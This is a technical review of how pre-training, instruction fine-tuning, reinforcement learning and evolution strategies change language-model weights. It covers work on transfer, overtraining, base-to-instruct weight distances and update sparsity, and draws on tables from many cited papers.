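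Web text contains some code, but most of the benefit of English pre-training for Python seems to have come from the English itself. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if 0.3% of their corpus had been Python. If code in the web text explained the whole benefit, adding another 0.3% of Python should have doubled the effective data, but the effective data increased by a factor of 4.5.

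With a small, fixed amount of Python training data, increasing model size kept improving pre-trained models but stopped improving models trained from scratch. Instruction fine-tuning similarly trains a very large model on comparatively little data.

At the other extreme, pre-training harmed models with about 1 million parameters and more than 100 million characters of Python. These models did better when trained from scratch, and the pre-trained ones failed to catch up even with far more data than a model of that size needs. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification", but they had done little to adapt the training settings to fine-tuning and did not investigate whether better settings would fix it. They also tested only next-token prediction, and only on Python. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) later modeled the test loss directly as a function of the number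 of pre-training steps and the number of fine-tuning examples.

### Earlier and later checkpoints of a language model

Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, made a less extreme comparison than a random start by varying the amount of pre-training. They used 18 datasets and two models, OLMo-1B and Llama 3 8B. Only OLMo-1B had public checkpoints from during pre-training, so they used the final version of Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned on single tasks, with 6,000 examples each, and separately on a mixture of instructions.

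With four worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the OLMo checkpoints improved over pre-training on some datasets and never improved on others. They improved on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and fine-tuning added nothing there at any checkpoint. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, scores stayed flat throughout pre-training. But fine-tuning on MNLI improved every checkpoint a great deal, and later checkpoints ended up better than earlier ones, until the benefit levelled off at around step 424,000. The fine-tuning examples were the same each time, so the difference between checkpoints came from their starting parameters. Pre-training had evidently made the parameters a better starting point for MNLI, even though the base model's answers did not show it.

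More pre-training also helped models fine-tuned on the same data handle a new prompt format, a result closer to instruction following. After fine-tuning, early pre-training checkpoints did well only if the test prompts had the same format as the fine-tuning examples. Later checkpoints did about as well when the test used a plain-language instruction instead.

It did not prevent forgetting. Models fine-tuned on classification lost an average of 61.4% of their performance on text-generation tasks across the checkpoints. Models fine-tuned on generation showed no significant change on classification, but the base model's scores on those tasks were already at chance and had little room to fall. As Sun and Dredze note, the checkpoint results come from a single small model.

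### Training from scratch can catch up

There is a good case that pre-training only saves time. He, Girshick and Dollár (*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, 2018) trained networks to find and outline objects in COCO, a set of about 118,000 annotated photographs. They started from either ImageNet weights or random ones and varied the length of training. They scored the networks by average precision, a percentage that is higher when a network finds the right objects and places boxes around them accurately.

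| Training steps on COCO | From random weights | From ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

The pre-trained start looks essential after the shortest training but makes no difference after the longest. He et al. found the same with a tenth of the COCO images. *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021) repeated the comparison on a newer kind of network. Pre-training made learning about four times faster, but two common kinds of pre-trained start gave worse final results than random initialisation.

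A model trained from scratch can catch up only if it has enough data to learn the features that pre-training would have given it. Kaiming He and colleagues estimate that training an image network from scratch takes roughly as much computation as pre-training and fine-tuning together, because the network has to learn edges and textures from the target images. Any large set of photographs can teach those, but an instruction dataset of 30 million tokens is a much poorer source of grammar and world knowledge. It is about two-millionths the size of the largest K2-Horizon model's pre-training data. With so little data, Hernandez and colleagues' Python experiments are the better guide, and in those the models trained from scratch stopped improving as they got larger.

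The objection does refute a stronger version of the argument, which holds that good generalisation requires being close to the pre-trained parameters even when the new task has plenty of data. Networks whose weights were never close to the ImageNet weights did just as well on new photographs.

### Longer pre-training can make a worse start

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that more pre-training can make a model a worse starting point for fine-tuning. They took OLMo-1B checkpoints with different amounts of pre-training and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of assistant conversations, using the best learning rate for each checkpoint. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of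 instruction following, and about 2% lower on the science questions in ARC. Overall, it performed about as well as a model pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pre-training brought no net benefit after fine-tuning, though the model was still a far better starting point than random weights.

They call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to "progressive sensitivity", meaning that the longer a model is pre-trained, the more a change of a given size to its weights harms its performance. To test this, they pre-trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then either added random noise to the weights or fine-tuned them at a fixed learning rate. In both cases, the damage to the model's predictions on ordinary web text grew with the amount of pre-training. At first the base model improved faster than the damage grew, but eventually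 the damage grew faster, so additional pre-training made the modified model worse.

Lowering the learning rate reduces the damage but may prevent the model from learning the new task. When Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the new task, longer pre-training still eventually worsened predictions on web text for four of six datasets and performance on the new task for two.

Their theory uses a linear network that learns one feature at a time. Suppose pre-training requires a feature of strength 1 and the new task requires strength 3. If pre-training is short, the feature is still at 0, and fine-tuning cannot raise it in this network. If pre-training is longer, the feature reaches 1, and fine-tuning moves it to 3.

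| | Final strength | Squared error on the pre-training task | Squared error on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter pre-training | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Longer pre-training | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The longer-trained model has forgotten more, but only because it was able to learn the new task. This example explains damage to old abilities, but not why OLMo-1B also became worse at following instructions.

Springer and colleagues did not see overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter. The largest K2-Horizon model received only about 40. If this ratio determines when overtraining begins, the largest models are far below that point, but the experiments did not establish that it does.

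### Tests of overtraining in 2026

Developers usually lower the learning rate during pre-training, so the later public OLMo-1B checkpoints have trained on more tokens and also at a lower rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this decay is a large part of the problem, because it leaves the model in a sharper region, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more.

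Their best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it only near the end. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once it fell, and forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this timing does not prove cause. The falling rate cannot be the only factor, since Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models and still found that sensitivity grew with the number of pre-training tokens.

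In the same paper, Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters at different learning rates and compared them at equal loss on the fine-tuning data. Higher rates rotated the models' internal activations further from those of the base model, and the models trained at those rates did worse on six tests of general ability. This supports the idea that staying close to the base model helps a model keep its existing abilities. The paper does not report how well the models answered unseen instructions, so it does not show whether staying close also helps them generalise to new requests.

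Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pre-trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters with and without learning rate decay. The models without decay had a higher loss at the end of pre-training, but after instruction fine-tuning they beat the best decayed model in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.4 points on average benchmark scores. The gain was 0.7 points for a 1-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens. The smallest gains are no larger than the differences among the decayed models, so the consistency across comparisons is more persuasive than any single result. Neyshabur and colleagues had earlier found a hint of the same effect in image models. Their ImageNet accuracy jumped each time the learning rate dropped, but checkpoints from just before and just after the drop were about equally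 good starting points.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a formula that connects sharpness with distance. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, then for small changes

$$\text{rise in pre-training loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 \, \kappa$$

where κ is the curvature of the pre-training loss in the direction of the change. An update of size 2 with a curvature of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.2. If the curvature is 0.4, the same update raises it by 0.8, and fine-tuning can move only half as far for the same damage. How near is near enough therefore depends on the base model. In their tests on a 60-million-parameter model the formula usually overestimated the damage, especially after long pre-training, but curvature did grow with the number of tokens.

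Watts and colleagues then pre-trained models with a method designed to find flatter regions of the loss surface. At each step, it temporarily shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. With this method, fine-tuning the 60-million-parameter model on code raised its pre-training loss by about 0.1 instead of 0.5, for the same loss on the code. They also applied the method late in the training of OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. The resulting base model scored slightly lower than the standard one (42.9 against 43.2), but after fine-tuning on the Tülu 3 instruction data, it lost 35% less of its general ability than the standard model did. They report no such benefit for a music dataset.

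Changing the fine-tuning can also help. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) returned to the OLMo-1B checkpoints and replaced the abrupt switch to instruction data with a gradual one. Training starts with only the pre-training loss, whose share falls steadily to zero, and then continues on instructions alone. This reduced the harm from overtraining without changing the starting parameters, so some of the damage that Springer and colleagues measured came from how fine-tuning moved the parameters away from their starting point.

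## Weight changes measured in released models

Many developers publish both a base model and the assistant they trained from it, so anyone can subtract one set of weights from the other. Wang did this for eight pairs from the Qwen2.5 (Alibaba), Llama (Meta), Mistral (Mistral AI) and Gemma (Google) families. The models have 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

A modern language model is mostly a stack of blocks with the same layout, each holding around ten tensors. An input layer before the blocks turns tokens into lists of numbers, and an output layer after them turns the last block's output into next-token probabilities. Wang calculated the relative weight change and the cosine similarity for each tensor, then averaged each measure over the tensors in a block.

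| Model | Mean relative change | Range across blocks | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.006 | 0.004–0.01 | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.011 | 0.01–0.02 | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | 0.01–0.02 | above 0.999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.998 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.049 | 0.04–0.08 | 0.998–0.999 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.110 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.991–0.995 |
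| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.156 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.990–0.995 |

In six of the eight pairs, post-training changed the weights by less than 5%. Wang writes in the abstract that every relative change is below 0.13 and that no tensors are identical, but the table lists 0.156 for Llama-3.2-1B, and the text counts two identical tensors in Qwen2.5-7B. Another table lists different means for three models: 0.016 for Mistral, 0.007 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.122 for Llama-3.2-1B. Wang does not explain the difference, but both tables show changes below 2% for Mistral and Qwen2.5-3B and above 10% for Llama-3.2-1B.

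Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured seven pairs of base and instruct models separately and found weight changes of 1.2% to 12.7%. The two papers share one pair, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for which Altaf reports 7.8% and Wang 4.5%. Altaf counted only the seven large matrices in each block, while Wang's average also includes small tensors. A Qwen2.5 block has 12 tensors, so if the other five had not changed at all, averaging over all 12 would lower Altaf's 7.8% to 4.6%.

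The changes are widespread as well as small. In six of Altaf's seven pairs, about 97% or more of the weights differ between the base and instruct models. In the seventh, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which changed least, 86% differ. Developers usually store weights to only eight significant binary digits, so rounding can hide a very small change.

### What the size of the change depends on

The eight models differ in size, data and post-training recipe all at once, so the table cannot show which of these determines the distance. Wang suggests that heavier reinforcement learning may explain the larger changes in Llama 3.2. Comparing successive releases shows how much the distance can vary within a family:

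| Family | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 0.610 (Gemma 1) | 0.049 (Gemma 2) |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.140 (v0.1) | 0.006 (v0.3) |
| Llama, 7B and 8B | 0.052 (Llama 2) | 0.045 (Llama 3.1) |

Instruct models generally stay close to their base, but Gemma 1 is an exception. A large distance can also mean that the instruct model was not fine-tuned from the published base model. Altaf found that the released supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main published base model. It appears to have been fine-tuned from a different checkpoint, stored on a separate branch, with which it had a similarity of 0.995.

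Wang also compared how far each model's weights moved with how much post-training changed its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The three models that moved least gained nothing or lost up to 2 points, while Gemma-2-2B and the two Llama 3.2 models gained 5 to 9 points. The correlation between distance and gain was 0.82, but with eight models a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.97. This result does not support the idea that staying closer produces better generalisation, but it is only weak evidence against it, because MMLU does not measure instruction following and the models' post-training recipes differed.

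A very small weight change can still affect how a model responds. Wang replaced all 32 blocks of Mistral's instruct model with those of the base model, which undid the 0.6% change. The MMLU score hardly moved (61.1 to 61.5), but the score on the ARC-Challenge science questions fell from 59.3 to 51.7. On 12 test prompts, the answers stayed coherent and factually correct, but the model went back to continuing text instead of following instructions. Twelve prompts are very few, but the result fits the view that post-training changes a model's way of responding more than its knowledge.

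### Similar weights come from shared training

Wang's neuron-shuffling test showed that models with the same architecture need not have similar weights. Wang also shuffled the attention heads, which look up information from earlier tokens, in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. This reduced the similarity of the attention weights from above 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15, again without changing what the block computes. High similarity therefore shows that post-training left each neuron and head in its original place. Even without shuffling, the two models in the mismatched OLMo pair have unrelated weights despite sharing an architecture.

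Relative weight change also has a weakness, because it can grow even when the outputs stay the same. Wang multiplied some of a block's internal signals by random factors between 0.5 and 2 and divided the weights that receive them by the same factors, which left the outputs unchanged. Cosine similarity stayed above 0.94, but relative weight change grew by a factor of 7 to 23.

### Loss between the base and instruct weights

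To find out whether the two models lie in one low-loss region, Wang moved the instruct model's blocks towards the base model's in ten equal steps and measured the loss on Wikipedia text at each step. In one version Wang moved a single block, and in another all the blocks together. The table gives the largest rise in loss above the instruct model's, in nats. A rise of one nat means the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of 2.7.

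| Model | One block at a time, worst block | All blocks together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.76 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.52 | 7.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 9.09 | 6.73 |

The four models at the top showed no barrier when all the blocks moved together. Their loss fell steadily on the way to the base weights and ended 0.04 to 0.09 nats lower, since base models are good at predicting ordinary text. The test did not measure whether the mixtures follow instructions.

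Almost all of the rise in loss in Llama-3.2-1B comes from its last block. Moving that block alone raised the loss by 2.76 nats, moving the first block raised it by about 0.15, and moving nearly all the others had no harmful effect.

The large figures are hard to interpret because Wang does not use the standard definition of a loss barrier. The standard definition, used in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), is the highest loss on the path minus the average loss of its two ends. Wang subtracts only the loss at the tuned end. For Llama-3.2-1B, the loss rose from 3.22 at the tuned end to 5.91 at the base end, which was the highest point on the path. Wang's method gives a barrier of about 2.7 nats, and the standard definition would give about 1.3.

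Only the blocks change along the path, so its base end combines the base model's blocks with the instruct model's input and output layers, and is not the released base model either. A loss of 5.91 means this hybrid typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 370. The result shows that the base model's last block does not work with the instruct model's output layer, not that there is a barrier between the two models Meta released. The same problem affects the figures for the Math and Coder models.

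### Continued pre-training moves models much further

Developers made Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math by continued pre-training, which means training a base model further on a large specialised corpus, here code or mathematics. In the abstract, Wang describes Coder as independently trained, but explains in the body of the paper that it started from the Qwen2.5 base model. The four specialist models Wang measured had cosine similarities of only 0.53 to 0.75 with their base models.

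Wang's text gives their relative weight changes as 0.30 to 0.47, while the table lists 0.831 for Coder-7B. The lower figures may be on a different scale. Coder-1.5B has a cosine similarity of 0.704 with its base. If the two sets of weights are equal in size, the relative change should be √(2 − 2 × 0.704) = 0.77, about twice the 0.358 in the table. Elsewhere Wang uses a symmetric version of the measure, which appears to give about half the usual value. Altaf found changes of 92% for Coder-1.5B and 156% for Math-1.5B, so these updates are roughly as large as the original weights.

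The specialised models, Coder and Math, suggest that a model can benefit from a pre-trained start without staying near it. Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) note in *Diffract* that continued pre-training of a general model gives better results than training a specialised model from scratch with the same computing budget. If that holds for Coder and Math, pre-training helped them even though their weights moved very far.

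Borodin and colleagues also found that models can sometimes still be mixed successfully after continued pre-training. They trained OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on a further 10 or 20 billion tokens of mathematics, instructions, code or general text, then mixed the weights of pairs that had started from the same base model. When the 1-billion-parameter base model had seen only 20 billion tokens, the mixtures scored worse on mathematics than linear interpolation between the two models' scores would predict. When it had seen 4 trillion tokens, they scored slightly better than predicted, and mixtures of the larger models scored clearly better.

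These paths joined two specialised models, whereas Wang's joined a specialist to its base. Borodin and colleagues also measured accuracy, not loss. Even so, their results make it unlikely that continued pre-training always takes a model out of the low-loss region. The amount of training probably matters, since Altaf notes that the Qwen specialists trained on far more data than the instruct models.

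### Adding one model's post-training to another

If post-training makes a small change that depends on the base model's existing features, the same change might work on a closely related base model. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, tested this with Llama 3 and its successor, Llama 3.1. They subtracted the Llama 3 base weights from the Llama 3 instruct weights and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model, with no further training:

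$$\Theta_{\text{new}} = \Theta_{\text{Llama 3.1 base}} + \left(\Theta_{\text{Llama 3 instruct}} - \Theta_{\text{Llama 3 base}}\right)$$

The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter models on four of the 12 tests. IFEval checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, GSM8K has school-level word problems, MATH has competition problems, and API-Bank tests the use of software tools.

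| Test | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base plus the difference | Llama 3 instruct | Llama 3.1 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 66.2 | 83.9 | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| GSM8K | 1.3 | 92.3 | 93.3 | 95.4 |
| MATH | 16.2 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 66.2 |
| API-Bank | 13.3 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 90.0 |

Averaged over the 12 tests, the new model reached about 95% of the score of Llama 3.1 instruct, as did the older, unmodified Llama 3 instruct model. The experiment therefore shows that post-training can be transferred to another base model, but at this size it gives little evidence that the transferred version benefits from the newer base. The 8-billion-parameter version did slightly better than the older instruct model of that size, reaching 90% against 89%.

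Adding weights in this way can work only if corresponding weights have similar functions in both base models. In two unrelated models, the neurons would be in different orders, so the difference would be added to the wrong weights. The success of the transfer suggests that the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models are closely related.

The method also worked after a small amount of continued pre-training. Cao and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 base models on a document about an unfamiliar subject, then added the existing post-training difference. The combined models correctly answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the subject, while the ordinary instruct models got none right. Scores on general tests mostly stayed about the same, but the 8-billion-parameter model's score on one tool-use test fell from 67.9 to 56.5.

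Cao and colleagues then multiplied the difference by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, which changed how far the model moved but not the direction. On most tests, scores were highest near 1 but changed little over this range. The exact distance therefore seems to matter little when the model moves in a direction that works.

### More instruction data moves a model further

Released models differ in too many other ways to show how the amount of data affects distance. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four nested subsets of Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 instructions and responses. They kept the learning rate and the number of passes through the data the same.

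Chen and colleagues wanted to identify a model's ancestors from its weights, so they used a more sensitive measure than cosine similarity. A weight matrix turns input patterns into output patterns, and it can be broken down into pairs of input and output directions, each pair with its own strength. They compared the 256 strongest output directions in the base model with those in the tuned model and scored how well the two sets line up, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. For each type of matrix, they averaged only the three worst-aligned directions in the three worst-aligned layers.

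| Fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B | Alignment with the base model |
|---|---|
| 5,200 Alpaca examples | 0.976 |
| 13,000 | 0.935 |
| 26,000 | 0.903 |
| 52,000 | 0.889 |
| Meta's own post-training | 0.814 |

More data moved the model further, though with diminishing effect. Every run made three passes through its data, so the largest dataset also meant ten times as many training steps as the smallest, about 1,220 compared with 120. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of new examples from that of longer training. It also compared only weights, so it does not show which of the four models followed new instructions best.

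The scores exaggerate the overall change because they average only the directions that moved most. When Chen and colleagues averaged over the 20 worst-aligned directions instead of the worst three, the score for the full Alpaca dataset rose from 0.889 to 0.979. A low score can also occur without any learning. Rounding the weights of Qwen2.5-7B to four bits, a common way to save memory, gave a score of 0.357, compared with 0.823 for its instruct version.

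### Equal distances can have opposite effects

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two models derived from it, an instruct model and a reasoning model. Post-training multiplied most of the singular values of the weight matrices by nearly the same factor and rotated the matching input and output directions together. He and Cao conclude that post-training mostly rearranges directions that pre-training had already formed, which would help explain why post-training depends on pre-training.

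Stable strengths are weak evidence for that conclusion, because they also stay stable under other kinds of change. Borodin and colleagues found that continued pre-training hardly altered them. Altaf found that adding random changes as large as the real post-training change to the weights altered a summary measure of the strengths by at most 0.5% in all seven base and instruct pairs.

The base version of Qwen3-0.6B solved 59.5% of the GSM8K problems, and the instruct version solved 64.5%. After a random change to the base model, matched in size to the real post-training update in each weight matrix, it solved 4% to 5%.

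Training on other text can move the weights as far as instruction fine-tuning does without teaching a model to follow instructions. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, on Wikipedia articles, and on the same articles with the words in random order, using about the same number of tokens each time. The weight updates had norms of 10.4, 12.1 and 12.3 respectively, but the instruction update was nearly orthogonal to the other two, with cosine similarities below 0.01.

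## How far different training methods move a model

Altaf's three runs applied one training method to different text. Other researchers have applied different training methods to the same starting model. Their comparisons show whether some methods leave the model closer to its starting parameters than others, and whether a model that stays closer keeps more of its abilities.

### Three training methods

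Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on fixed example responses, so it raises the probability even of tokens that the model considers very unlikely.

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning trains a model on responses it writes itself. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common version, the model writes several responses to each prompt and a program scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive result and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right, they all get zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

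Evolution strategies (ES) train a model without computing gradients. Each step makes copies of the model, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, and measures how well each copy does the task. The original weights then shift in the direction of the noise in the copies that scored above average and away from the noise in the others.

### Sparse updates and rounding

RL seems to leave most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten released models before and after RL and found that about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. After SFT, 85% or more had changed. The paper uses "RL" broadly, to include methods such as DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse responses. In the four models that learned from responses they generated during training, 14% to 32% of the weights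 changed.

The changed weights were in nearly every weight matrix. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training of two models, updating only those weights. The new models matched or outperformed those from the first run, and no weight differed between the two runs by more than 0.0001.

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Weights are usually stored in bf16, a format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. For a weight of exactly 1/64, or 0.015625, the next larger bf16 number is 0.015747, a gap of 0.000122. An increase of less than half that gap (0.000061, or 1/256 of the weight) rounds back to the old value.

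Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. A typical rate for RL is 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is far too small to change the weight's bf16 value in one step. Training programs usually keep a second, more precise copy of the weights in which small steps add up, so the bf16 value would change after 21 steps in the same direction. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, which OLMo 2 reached in SFT, it would change after seven steps. A smaller weight, such as 1/4096, has a much lower threshold and would change at the first RL step.

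Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights in five models trained with GRPO kept the same bf16 value after a training step, although about 99% of the gradients were not zero. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their RL training with 32-bit numbers. The model performed just as well, but its weight updates were no longer sparse.

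Mukherjee and colleagues' count also missed some changes, because it treated any difference of up to 0.00001 as no change. A weight of 0.0002 could therefore change by 5% and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tolerance proportional to the size of each weight and examined a different set of models. RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 19% unchanged. RL still left more weights unchanged than SFT did, but the share varied much more than in the earlier figures.

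Rounding at each step can't be the whole explanation, because the precise copy keeps the small updates. A thousand steps of 0.000003 in one direction would move a weight by 0.003, about 49 times the threshold in the example. Most weights must therefore move back and forth or receive much smaller updates.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the starting model determines where the visible changes occur. They compared five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and versions of RL. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In the block they report, this overlap averaged 55% to 60%, depending on the matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

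They also found that RL tends not to change "principal weights", the ones that contribute most to a matrix's strongest input and output patterns, while SFT does tend to change them. Training only the principal weights with RL worked badly, but training small, non-principal weights came close to ordinary RL. Rounding may contribute to both results. Principal weights tend to be large, and the larger a weight is, the larger the update required to change the bf16 value that the model uses to compute its responses.

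### How far RL moves the weights

The number of weights that change is a poor measure of how much they change. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) measured relative weight change in two RL runs. One run trained every weight of a 14-billion-parameter model, and the other trained a 32-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them.

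Verma's table gives the overall change as 0.001010% for the full run and 0.000145% for LoRA, but the percent signs are probably a mistake. For the main groups of weights, the table lists changes of 0.00106 to 0.00114 and 0.000146 to 0.000168, without percent signs. The overall figure is a kind of average of the group figures, so it can't be a hundred times smaller than the figures for the groups that hold most of the weights. Without the percent signs, the overall changes are about 0.1% for the full run and 0.015% for LoRA. The larger of these is a sixth of the smallest base-to-instruct change that Wang measured.

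Verma rejects the idea that RL trains a small subnetwork, because no weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix. But this threshold is much looser than the one Mukherjee and colleagues used. For a matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02, it is 0.0002, which is 20 times their tolerance. Every change was therefore small, but most weights may not have changed at all.

RL training on mathematics changed the 14-billion-parameter model's parameters by only 0.1% in relative terms, but its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 45.8% to 22.2% when it reasoned at length before answering. A LoRA run on a model of the same size scored 46.7%. Verma attributes the drop to changes in the input and output layers, which LoRA left untouched, but no run changed those layers alone.

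### Evolution strategies move the weights about 100 times as far

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) test most directly whether a good solution has to be near the starting parameters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, with ES and with GRPO. They used four tasks, each with only 200 training prompts: Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), mathematics problems, chemistry questions and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). The table shows accuracy after training on a single task.

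| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

Hoy and colleagues then trained the model on the four tasks one after another, using 100 ES steps per task. After each task, they measured the model's MMLU score, which was 77.5% before training, and its distance from the starting weights.

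| After training on | ES distance | GRPO distance | Ratio | ES, MMLU | GRPO, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 87.3 | 1.00 | 87 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Mathematics | 122.8 | 1.15 | 107 | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 1.65 | 91 | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| BoolQ | 173.0 | 1.84 | 94 | 73.8% | 78.3% |

ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO. Final accuracy across the four tasks averaged 74.0% for ES and 75.2% for GRPO, over three runs of each. The ES changes were also more widespread. About 88% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001 under GRPO, compared with less than 4% under ES.

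Hoy and colleagues found no barrier between the two solutions, measured by accuracy rather than loss. They mixed the two sets of final weights in proportions of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25, and the accuracy of each mixture was close to or above the straight line between the accuracies of the two models. As with the fine-tuned image models that Neyshabur and colleagues compared, training from a shared start led to solutions in one connected region. Here, that region contained two solutions at very different distances from the start.

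### The random-walk explanation

Moving the weights in most directions has little effect on the score for a given task. In these directions, the scores of the noisy copies don't show whether the noise helped, but ES still adds some of it to the weights at every step, so the weights drift randomly. Gradient descent would not move the weights in these directions, because the gradient there is zero.

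Hoy and colleagues derive the expected distance for a model in which every direction behaves this way:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \theta_T - \theta_0 \rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\, T\, d}{N}$$

Here α is the step size, *T* the number of steps, *d* the number of weights and *N* the number of noisy copies. Their settings were α = 0.00075 and *N* = 30, and the model has about 4 billion weights. After 100 steps the formula gives

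$$\sqrt{\frac{0.00075^2 \times 100 \times 4 \times 10^9}{30}} \approx 87$$

The measured distance after 100 steps was 87.3. Random steps partly cancel out, so four times as many steps should only double the distance. The formula gives 173 after 400 steps, and the measured distance was 173.0. Because the formula has no adjustable constants, this is strong evidence that nearly all the distance came from random movement. The formula also fitted Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to within a few percent.

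Each weight moved very little. A distance of 87 spread over 4 billion weights means a typical change of about 0.0014 per weight. The total is large because it includes billions of changes that mostly have no effect on the task.

ES seems to have improved accuracy largely through changes to the weights that differ from GRPO's. Hoy and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.0001 between the first ES update and the GRPO update. If the ES update contained the whole GRPO update plus unrelated noise 87 times as large, the similarity would be about 1/87, or 0.011.

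Total distance is thus a poor way to compare training methods, because it counts movement equally whether or not it changes the model's answers. It can still be informative within one method. When ES ran for 300 steps per task instead of 100, the model lost much more of its accuracy on earlier tasks. A large enough random change can also be harmful, as Altaf found with Qwen3-0.6B. In the single run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES while the model learned the other three tasks, but rose slightly under GRPO.

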